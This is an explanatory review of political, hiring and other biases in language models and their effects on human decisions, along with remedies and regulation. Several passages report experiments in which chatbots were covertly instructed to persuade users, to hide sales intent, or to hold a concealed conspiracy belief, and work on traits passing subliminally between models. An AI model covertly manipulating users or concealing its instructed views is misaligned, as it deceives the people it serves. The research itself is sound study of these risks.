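Developers often train one model on another's answers, which is called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether this passes on opinions. They took two versions of Llama 3.1 8B with opposite preferences and had each answer 5,000 questions from each of three standard tests, covering common-sense reasoning, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on those answers. In every combination, the teacher's preferences carried over to the student, although the training included no opinion questions.

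This resembles subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a typical experiment. A model told to love owls continues sequences of numbers, the researchers remove any answer that hints at owls, and a second model trains on the rest. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the trait passes on mainly when both models start as the same model, which would limit the effect between rival vendors' models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer evidence that traits can pass between different models if the questions cover a broad range of subjects. In the results from Liu and colleagues, however, mathematics questions alone were enough.

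Distillation can therefore spread a leaning from one vendor's models to another's, but it doesn't explain how the first model got it. Outsiders also rarely know which models a vendor has used as teachers.

### The change in hiring

In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names and men, while most later models favoured Black names and women or showed no clear gap. Pre-training text alone is unlikely to explain the change, because the web's older text did not disappear between 2023 and 2026. Post-training is a better explanation, since Bhatia and colleagues showed that changing the examples can quickly shift a model's positions.

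But the audit by Gao and colleagues cannot establish that post-training caused the reversal. They examined only the finished models, which may have differed in size, training text and post-training, and the reversal depends on a single older model.

A stronger test would be to run the same paired résumés through OLMo 3 at each stage of training. The earliest version may not follow instructions well enough to act as a hiring manager, but researchers could compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". If the gap between names appeared only after post-training, that would be direct evidence that post-training produces it, at least in OLMo 3.

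### Shared leanings and outliers

The best-supported explanation for the political leaning shared by rival vendors' models is that it starts in the training text. OLMo 3 leaned left before post-training, and separately collected datasets have a similar political mix. Post-training on examples that are even more one-sided may then strengthen the leaning, although it also teaches models to answer neutrally more often. This evidence comes from small open models, and the vendors of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish their training data.

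The same explanation may not hold for other shared leanings. Post-training is a more likely cause of the preference for women and Black applicants, because its direction seems to have changed between model generations. None of these studies explains why models favour the first candidate on a list.

Deliberate choices by vendors best explain the outliers. If web text alone determined a model's politics, Grok should resemble its rivals, yet it was the only one of eight models in Khetan and Khetan's test without a significant lean to the left. Gemini is an outlier because it nearly always gave both sides in the Washington Post's test. In Buyl and colleagues' 2024 test, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI were closer to Grok than to Gemini, so a vendor's position relative to its rivals may change within a couple of years. The evidence for deliberate choice is indirect, because it comes from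 differences between finished models and not from records of what xAI or Google did.

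## Do the leanings reach the decisions of people who ask?

A model's leaning matters in practice only if people act on its advice. Suppose that recruiters without advice choose the woman from two similar candidates in a share q of cases. The model recommends her in a share a of cases, and recruiters follow it in a share f of cases and otherwise decide as before. The woman's share is then

(1 − f)q + fa,

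so the advice changes it by f(a − q). Rozado's 22 models chose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time. If recruiters would otherwise split evenly and they follow the model half the time, women's share rises by 0.5 × 6.9, or about 3.5 points.

Audits of models measure a, but measuring f requires experiments with people. When many people consult models that lean the same way, their decisions may also shift together, so that their mistakes no longer cancel out.

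### Choosing candidates with biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates had similar qualifications: two White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, and the researchers excluded any answer that included him, so every remaining answer had both White men and one of the other two, or the reverse.

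The table shows the results for high-status jobs.

| Recommendations | Share favouring White candidates | Participants who chose two White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

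Participants matched the moderate bias almost exactly. Under severe bias in either direction, f was about 0.8. For low-status jobs, it was about 0.7.

The 90 per cent refers to shortlists, so it can't be compared directly with the callback gaps in other audits. Under severe bias for White candidates, participants chose each White candidate about 95 per cent of the time and each of the others about 55 per cent, a gap of 40 percentage points. Under moderate bias, the gap was 25 points.

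Those gaps are far larger than the leanings of recent chatbots, which reached at most about three points in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. Wilson and colleagues based their moderate level of bias on embedding models, the text-matching systems that favoured White-associated names in earlier work. The experiment is good evidence that people pass on a model's bias, but employers who use current chatbots are likely to encounter a much smaller bias, possibly in the other direction.

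Participants could also follow the recommendations without choosing a clearly weaker candidate, because the four suitable candidates were about equally good. A recruiter who sees a clear difference in quality may resist the advice. But doubting the software did little to reduce its influence. Participants who called the recommendations poor still chose far fewer White candidates for high-status jobs when the advice was severely biased against White candidates.

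Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared three ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform: recruiters' own searches of a CV database, automatic matching, and a combination of the two. The recruiters' lists were fairer to both sexes than the automatic ones. The fairest lists came from recruiters who, rather than simply copying the software's suggestions, looked at them first and then searched for more candidates. These recruiters could add people the software had missed, unlike Wilson and colleagues' participants, who had only five résumés. If recruiters chose how to search, differences in how careful they were may explain part of the result.

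### Dividing a city budget

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk to GPT-3.5-turbo, which had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They drafted a budget, sent it to the model for comments, exchanged at least three messages with it and then made a final decision.

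Democrats who talked to the conservative model moved about 8 per cent of the budget. They cut education by 5.7 points and welfare by 2.7, and added 5.5 to veterans and 3.0 to public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal model moved a similar amount, mainly from public safety to education. These figures compare final budgets with first drafts, but the largest shifts also differed significantly from those in the neutral group.

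In the other task, participants discussed obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. On such topics, Democrats who used the conservative model had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift compared with Democrats who used the neutral one. On topics that liberals usually support, the neutral model itself moved both parties' supporters to the left, and the liberal model had no further effect. A comparison with the neutral group can therefore miss influence that all the models share.

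About 54 per cent of the participants with a biased model recognised the bias, and it influenced them about as much as those who did not, though the sample was too small to rule out that recognising it gave some protection. The models used much the same persuasion techniques but stressed different considerations, such as safety or fairness.

The budget task resembles a request for advice, since 48 per cent of participants asked the model what it thought of the allocation. But the instructions produced a much stronger leaning than a model has by default. On the Political Compass Test, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76 per cent of the questions, while the liberal version took a position on all of them. In addition, Fisher and colleagues measured only the immediate effect.

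### Why a persuasion test is different

In most persuasion tests, researchers choose the issue, assign participants to a conversation and tell the model to change the participants' minds. They then compare the participants' opinions with a control group's. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations.

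In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41 per cent, more persuasive than a 200-word message. This implies effects of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversations' effect remained after a month.

These tests do not show how often people would choose to have such a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

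Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political debate.

The small average may partly reflect how rarely the topic arose. If 5 per cent of users had a conversation as effective as the open one and the rest did not discuss the topic, the average shift would be about 1 point (0.05 × 21). The experiment therefore measures a chatbot's influence over weeks of ordinary use, not its influence on someone who asks it about the policy.

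People who ask a model for advice often have a decision to make and may not have a firm view. The model does not need to raise the subject or win an argument to influence them. Open persuasion tests may overstate how often people meet a slanted argument, and covert tests may understate how much a slanted answer affects someone who wants advice.

Shopping with a chatbot is closer to asking for advice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), more than half of participants chose promoted products even after a warning that the chatbot would promote some of them. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share fell to 40.7 per cent. Hidden persuasion also had less effect than open persuasion with the political chatbot. But the shopping chatbot was set up to sell products, unlike a chatbot with an unintended leaning.

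In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the strong effects in experiments have not appeared in the real world. This is a reason to doubt predictions of mass persuasion, but tilted advice could still have an effect, because a small shift spread over thousands of hiring decisions would be hard to see without a control group.

### Advice that changes spending

Advice can also change what people do without changing what they believe. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. One group received information about past inflation, another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their own spending and saving, a third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

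Most people asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally advised them to cut spending. The conversation changed how strongly people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty, their explanations of inflation and their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged. A study that measured only opinions, like the one by Velez and colleagues, could miss such an effect.

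This experiment is the closest of these to ordinary advice, because the researchers did not try to bias the assistant. It is less clear whether its advice to spend less was a leaning, since that advice may have suited many of the households. Someone who expects prices to rise may have reason to make a large purchase sooner, but someone short of money may need to cut back.

If many households followed the same advice, the collective effect could also be good. The tilt towards diversified funds and larger savings in the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues may be an example. But the simulation assumes that everyone follows the advice, and these experiments are meant to measure whether people do.

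### Have models' errors reached human forecasters?

Metaculus is a website where people estimate the probability of future events and see a combined community forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) used the site's records to test whether errors that language models share had passed into human forecasts.

Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. As with the résumé ratings in Kim and colleagues' study, measuring every model against the same standard overstates how much their flaws overlap. For example, two models that answered 50 per cent to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

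The main test used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each one, Spiro took the last community forecast before 1 November 2022 and the first after 1 February 2023, and fitted the equation

Δ = β₀ + β₁R + β₂D + ε.

Here Δ is the change in the community forecast, R is the distance from the earlier forecast to the true outcome, D is the distance from the earlier forecast to the models' forecast, and ε covers everything else. People and models may both move towards the truth as news arrives, so β₁ captures that movement and β₂ captures any further movement towards the models' forecast.

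The community moved in the models' direction, with a correlation of 0.20, but movement towards the truth explained most of this. The estimate of β₂, which measures any extra pull towards the models' forecast, was 0.023, with a standard error of 0.025. If the models' forecast was 40 points above the community's, the extra pull would be about 0.9 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a slight push away to a pull of about 3 points.

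A study of this size would have only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the estimate. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would take about 1,300 questions, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of their number. That is more than the roughly 500 that Spiro suggests would be enough.

The timing also makes an effect unlikely. The second forecast came about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have relied on it. The models Spiro used for comparison came out later, so anyone who consulted ChatGPT saw a different model's answers. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to a model, since their average squared error was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models. The result is therefore weak evidence about recruiters or officials who use current models.

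Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT, people and models tended to err in the same direction on the same topics, with a correlation of 0.87 across five categories. The models may have learned these errors from human writing, though five categories are too few to establish this. If they did, their advice would reinforce existing mistakes instead of adding new ones.

### How a more accurate algorithm can make employers worse off

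In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model, or on models that make similar errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can do harm even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the ones it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) explains the 2021 result, which concerns two firms that hire in random order, one person each.

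In an invented example, two firms rank three candidates, one outstanding and two ordinary. Each firm's own algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate first 80 per cent of the time and last 20 per cent. A shared algorithm ranks that candidate first 90 per cent of the time and last 10 per cent. All three algorithms err independently of one another.

If each firm uses its own algorithm, both overlook the outstanding candidate 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both use the shared algorithm, they overlook the candidate 10 per cent of the time, because the second firm repeats the first one's mistake. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate.

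| | Other firm uses its own algorithm | Other firm uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own algorithm | 48% | 44% |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 54% | 45% |

A firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 45 per cent chance of hiring the candidate instead of 48. With these numbers, the trap exists only if the shared algorithm is between about 89 and 96 per cent accurate. Above that range, the shared algorithm finds the candidate more often than two separate algorithms do. Below it, a firm whose rival has adopted the shared algorithm does better by keeping its own.

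### Are the objections to monoculture overstated?

Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. The best-known objection is that a shared algorithm could lead every firm to reject the same people. They reply that sharing an algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If one firm hires its first choice, the next firm hires the runner-up, so the same number of people remain without work whether firms use one algorithm or many.

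This need not conflict with the simulation by Kim and colleagues, in which a shared model left 75 per cent of applicants without an interview. That simulation counted interviews, and the same people can get all of them, but each person can take only one job. Hedden and Raghavan think an interview is often of little value to someone who does not get the job.

A shared algorithm could still exclude a particular group. If every available algorithm ranked some group last, using only one would put that whole group behind all other applicants, while a mixture might give some of its members jobs. If no algorithm were that extreme, only a mixture could exclude a whole group, and only by chance.

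Using several algorithms doesn't guarantee that people take turns being hired either. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B is left without a job. If both rankings reverse the following year, the firms hire C and A, and B is out of work again.

Another objection is that applicants can more easily tailor their applications to one algorithm than to many. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an applicant can also target one firm's algorithm, and that a mix of algorithms rewards people with the time and money to apply widely. They conclude that these considerations do not clearly favour either system.

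Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent information more seriously, but they doubt that it is usually large. Separate algorithms make related errors, which reduces the benefit of having several. Firms can gain by seeking information that their rivals lack, and in one model of such competition, the best arrangement produces at most twice the overall welfare that firms achieve by choosing for themselves. A single algorithm could also average many independent estimates. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, this combined algorithm chose the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did somewhat worse. But someone would have to pay for all those estimates, and Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that this may not be practical.

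The objection they find most convincing is about learning over time. If the first few recruiters ignore a good candidate, a shared platform may stop showing that candidate, so no one discovers the mistake. Separate systems are more likely to give the candidate another chance. In their simulations, people used past results to choose between two options. Society identified the better option less often when everyone shared the same information than when separate groups learned independently.

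### A shared favourite in a freight market

How long a shared preference lasts can depend on the rules of the market. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated 30 days in which 50 companies used GPT, Claude or Gemini models to choose among 20 freight carriers. Each day, every model ranked three carriers for a load, which went to the highest-ranked one with enough capacity left.

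On the first day, up to 76 per cent of requests went to one carrier, the most common first choice of all three vendors' models. This may not have been a leaning, because carriers differed in price and reliability, and in one simulated market an especially cheap carrier was also highly reliable. But no carrier could serve that many customers at once.

The excess loads went to second and third choices, and the popular carrier raised its price. If demand was π times its capacity, the next day's price was

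p′ = p × [1 + 0.10(π − 1)],

within upper and lower limits. A carrier with three times as much demand as it could serve therefore raised its price by 20 per cent. The models responded by trying cheaper carriers, including some without ratings, which could then earn them. Demand spread out even though the companies kept using the same models.

Showing each carrier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the companies' gains from trade. Mixing models from the three vendors, shuffling the list of carriers or showing which carriers were popular had no clear effect. With GPT and Gemini, concentration rose sharply once there were more than about ten carriers to choose from, while with Claude it stayed flat.

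In this market, the models made the choices themselves, so the simulation does not test whether people would have followed their advice. The market's corrective forces, scarcity and rising prices, are also missing from some other decisions. A carrier runs out of lorries and a job candidate can accept only one offer, but any number of governments can adopt the same economic policy on a model's advice without using it up or making it more expensive.

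## What reduces a leaning?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to lean. Two of three models kept most of their self-preference when told to ignore who wrote a résumé, but instructions against racial and gender bias had worked well in earlier hiring tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt looks more like a real employer's.

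### Instructions that stop working

The researchers took 111 real résumés for IT jobs, varied the candidate's apparent race and gender, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to three paragraphs on fairness. One instruction forbade discrimination in favour of disadvantaged groups as well as against them.

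With a plain prompt, the instructions kept the gaps to about 2 points or less in every model. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, the location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gaps were about 12 points overall and 15 with some individual instructions. The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

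Meta's page mentioned "people from all backgrounds", which might have caused the gap, but a similar one remained after the researchers deleted all such phrases. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the gap in the commercial models. The gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. *Minimal But Conditional*, which also added language about company culture, found very small gaps in three models current in July 2026, so newer models may be more reliable. An employer still needs to test with its own prompt, because testing with a plain prompt would have made all the models in Karvonen and Marks's study look unbiased.

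Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning. Yet Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. In one case, it accepted Tamika Williams on the grounds that her skills from government work were transferable, and rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly on the grounds that his experience was mainly in government and the military. A manager who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect bias.

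### Moving the model to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks' own remedy leaves the prompt alone and changes the numbers that make up the model's internal activity. They first ran invented descriptions of people through the model and averaged the activity for two groups, such as people with Black-associated and White-associated names. Call these averages r₊ and r₋. The difference between them, after an adjustment for how much each number normally varies, gives a direction u that separates the groups. The midpoint between the groups along this direction is

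b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u).

When the model reads a real résumé, the edit replaces its activity v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Here v · u is the activity's position along the direction u. Suppose the two groups average 3 and 7, so the midpoint is 5. The edit moves a résumé at 6.2 down by 1.2 and one at 3.5 up by 1.5, so both end up at 5. Nothing changes in directions at right angles to u. The researchers did this for race and gender together, at every layer of the model and every word fragment. When they moved the activity to zero instead of the midpoint, Gemma 3 could no longer give valid answers.

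The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all four open-weight models, and usually to below 1. It also worked on résumés without names. When the researchers added a mention of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, models favoured those candidates over ones with a link to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had built the edit from other signals of race, and a college can also signal prestige, but the edit still removed most of this gap.

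The table shows the side effects. MMLU is a general-knowledge exam for language models, and the acceptance rates come from the realistic prompts.

| Model | MMLU score | Candidates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

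Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to the correction of the bias, but the edit must also have made Gemma 3 12B more lenient. If two groups are the same size, raising the lower acceptance rate to match the higher one lifts the average by half the gap. Even a gap of 15 points would therefore explain a rise of only 7.5 points, and this model's average rose by 13.5.

An edit like this corrects only the leanings that someone has looked for. According to *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), models favour female and Black candidates but penalise disabled ones, and post-training shifts their internal activity towards both tendencies. A model corrected for race and gender could still penalise disabled applicants. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that pushing models along an internal direction linked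 to expertise also changed their hiring rates.

The original information may also survive an edit. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a common technique that pushes Llama 2 7B towards words for the other gender. Afterwards, a newly trained classifier could recover the original gender from the model's activity 99 per cent of the time, up from 78 per cent. This is a reason to test the midpoint edit further, but it doesn't show that the midpoint edit fails, because the technique tested adds a push instead of moving everyone to a midpoint.

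### Changing the attitude to risk

A similar edit can make a model bolder or more cautious. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) had Gemma 2 9B choose between two gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with different probabilities. In the next round, the model compared the gamble it had chosen with a new one. After 3,000 rounds, the researchers used the winners to infer which mixtures of risk and reward the model preferred. They then recorded the model's internal activity as it judged each gamble and used a regression to find the direction that best predicted these preferences. They added this direction to the activity at varying strengths, much as in the altruism experiment on Llama.

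They tested the edit on four standard choices, such as one between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. A positive push moved the model towards the gambles and a negative push towards the certain amounts. A simpler direction, based on the difference between words like "danger" and words like "safety", had little effect on these choices.

The push also affected how the model rated and described 150 risky activities, some of them dishonest. When pushed towards risk, the model described stealing a cable television connection as "a slightly more minor offense" than some other thefts. A vendor that wanted bolder portfolios might therefore also get a model that treats wrongdoing as less serious. Zhu and colleagues did not test investment advice, and their method cannot determine how strong the push should be, because the right level of risk depends on the client, whereas a correction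 between two racial groups can aim for the midpoint.

Both edits involve reading and changing the model's internal activity while it runs, so they require access to its weights, the numbers set by training. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this with a downloadable model, but only the vendor can do it with GPT, Claude or Gemini. Karvonen and Marks therefore tested instructions on those models but not the edit.

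### What users can do

People without access to the weights can change only what they send the model, for example by leaving out irrelevant details. The models Rozado tested stopped favouring women when neutral labels replaced the names, but other lines of a résumé, such as alumni networks, can reveal the same information. An official who wants a policy assessed can leave out the minister's party and turn off the chatbot's memory.

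Swapping the order of the options and asking again shows which candidates are nearly tied. The models in Rozado's study chose the woman about 70 per cent of the time when she came first and 43 per cent when she came second. If the two answers were independent, they would conflict for 53 per cent of pairs, and a recruiter could treat those candidates as equal. But the woman would win 65 per cent of the pairs where the answers agreed, compared with 57 per cent of all choices. Swapping removes the effect of order but not of gender, so the recruiter also needs to hide the names.

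Asking from opposing positions helps with sycophancy. An official can ask once as a supporter of a policy and once as an opponent, then rely mainly on the points that appear in both answers. Averaging the two answers would still leave a leaning. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, models were closer to Democrats on roughly 29 per cent of items when a conservative asked and 89 per cent when a progressive did, using the midpoints of the ranges. The average, 59 per cent, is closer to an even split than the default of about 74 per cent, but it still leans left.

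Consulting several vendors' models works only if they lean differently. Suppose three models each choose the woman 56.9 per cent of the time, independently of one another. The majority then chooses her

3 × 0.569² − 2 × 0.569³ ≈ 60.3 per cent

of the time. Voting cancels out random variation but not a leaning that all the voters share, so the panel leans further than any of its members. This could easily happen in hiring, because the later models that Gao and colleagues tested either favoured women or showed no clear gap. Voting reduced self-preference in the résumé experiment because the two small models on the panel had little of it. On political questions, adding Grok to a panel would probably bring in a different leaning.

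### Detecting a change from outside

A vendor can alter a model's politics overnight by rewriting its system prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test that can detect this without access to the model's weights. An auditor collects two batches of answers by asking the model the same open-ended questions at two different times, converts the answers to embeddings, averages them within each batch and measures how similar the two averages are. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the batches many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles make the averages as dissimilar as the original ones, the test flags a change.

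In one experiment, the researchers wrote system prompts that made the model believe a conspiracy theory but told it not to mention this, then asked it only general political questions. The test detected all 62 changes in GPT-4o and 61 of 62 in Claude Sonnet 4, with one false alarm for each model among 38 unchanged prompts. It also detected all 37 changes in an experiment with a real system prompt from Grok 4.

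The test detects only changes, so it would miss a leaning that was there from the start. It does not show which way the model moved, and a harmless update could also trigger it. Frequent checks need a stricter threshold, because a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, run weekly, would raise at least one false alarm in 93 per cent of years.

### Laws, contracts and a lawsuit

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). In December 2025 the state comptroller called the law's enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). State auditors found 17 cases of possible non-compliance among 32 companies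 where the city had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). According to the comptroller's statement, the city struggled to identify violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

The required audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but they need not cover age, disability, list order or self-preference. They usually compare real applicants, so differences in qualifications can hide a leaning or be mistaken for one.

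The European Union's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk, but the rules for it will not apply until 2 December 2027. Lawmakers postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one standard had appeared by October, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The act's list of high-risk uses does not include investment advice.

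The court in the Workday lawsuit has not yet decided whether the company's software discriminates. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject a class action that it says could include millions of applicants, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined an age discrimination claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the hearing is set for 9 March 2027. Workday argues that employers make the decisions and that no evidence shows its AI scored most of these people. The disputed features match résumés to jobs or find past applicants, so even a verdict might reveal little about chatbots.

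The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires new US federal contracts for language models to address two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules for these models. They must ask vendors for documents such as a usage policy, but they don't have to ask for the results of bias tests, and the memorandum discourages them from demanding model weights. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

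A proposed contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, would go further. The March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality, and the June draft dropped that qualifier, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The government could also test models with undisclosed benchmarks, the law firm Alston & Bird notes. In August, the contractors' group CGP (2026) objected that most contractors use other companies' models and cannot guarantee that those models are neutral.

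The neutrality principle forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments, so a leaning that a model picked up from its training text might not violate it. The memorandum also exempts national security systems, where a leaning towards military force could do the most harm.

### Neutral by which standard?

Karvonen and Marks' edit aims for equal treatment. Gao and colleagues support the same target, arguing that a tilt towards Black candidates is no fairer than one towards White candidates. A uniform tilt towards Black candidates would also be a poor way to offset employers' preference for White names. The companies in the experiment by Kline and colleagues differed widely in that preference, so the same tilt everywhere would overcorrect at the fair ones and do too little at the worst ones.

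In politics, the nearest equivalent to equal treatment is giving both sides' arguments equal space, which can conflict with accuracy. Of the 878 economic findings that Lee and colleagues used, 507 matched the interventionist view and 371 the free-market view. A model required to side with each view equally often would make 439 predictions for each, and at least 68 of them would be wrong. The federal memorandum requires both truthfulness and neutrality but does not specify which takes priority when they conflict.

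If a model matches public opinion, experts don't have to define the centre. However, the model would then argue for the death penalty in the United States, where most people support it, and might argue against it elsewhere. It would also repeat any factual mistake that most people make.

The forecasts and the value judgements in policy advice may need different standards. If a vendor rewards a model for balance throughout a briefing on the minimum wage, the forecast of job losses may become less accurate. Rewarding only accuracy would leave the vendor with no standard for how the model weighs those losses against higher pay. Graders could score the two parts separately, checking the forecast against the evidence and the value judgement for fair treatment of both sides.
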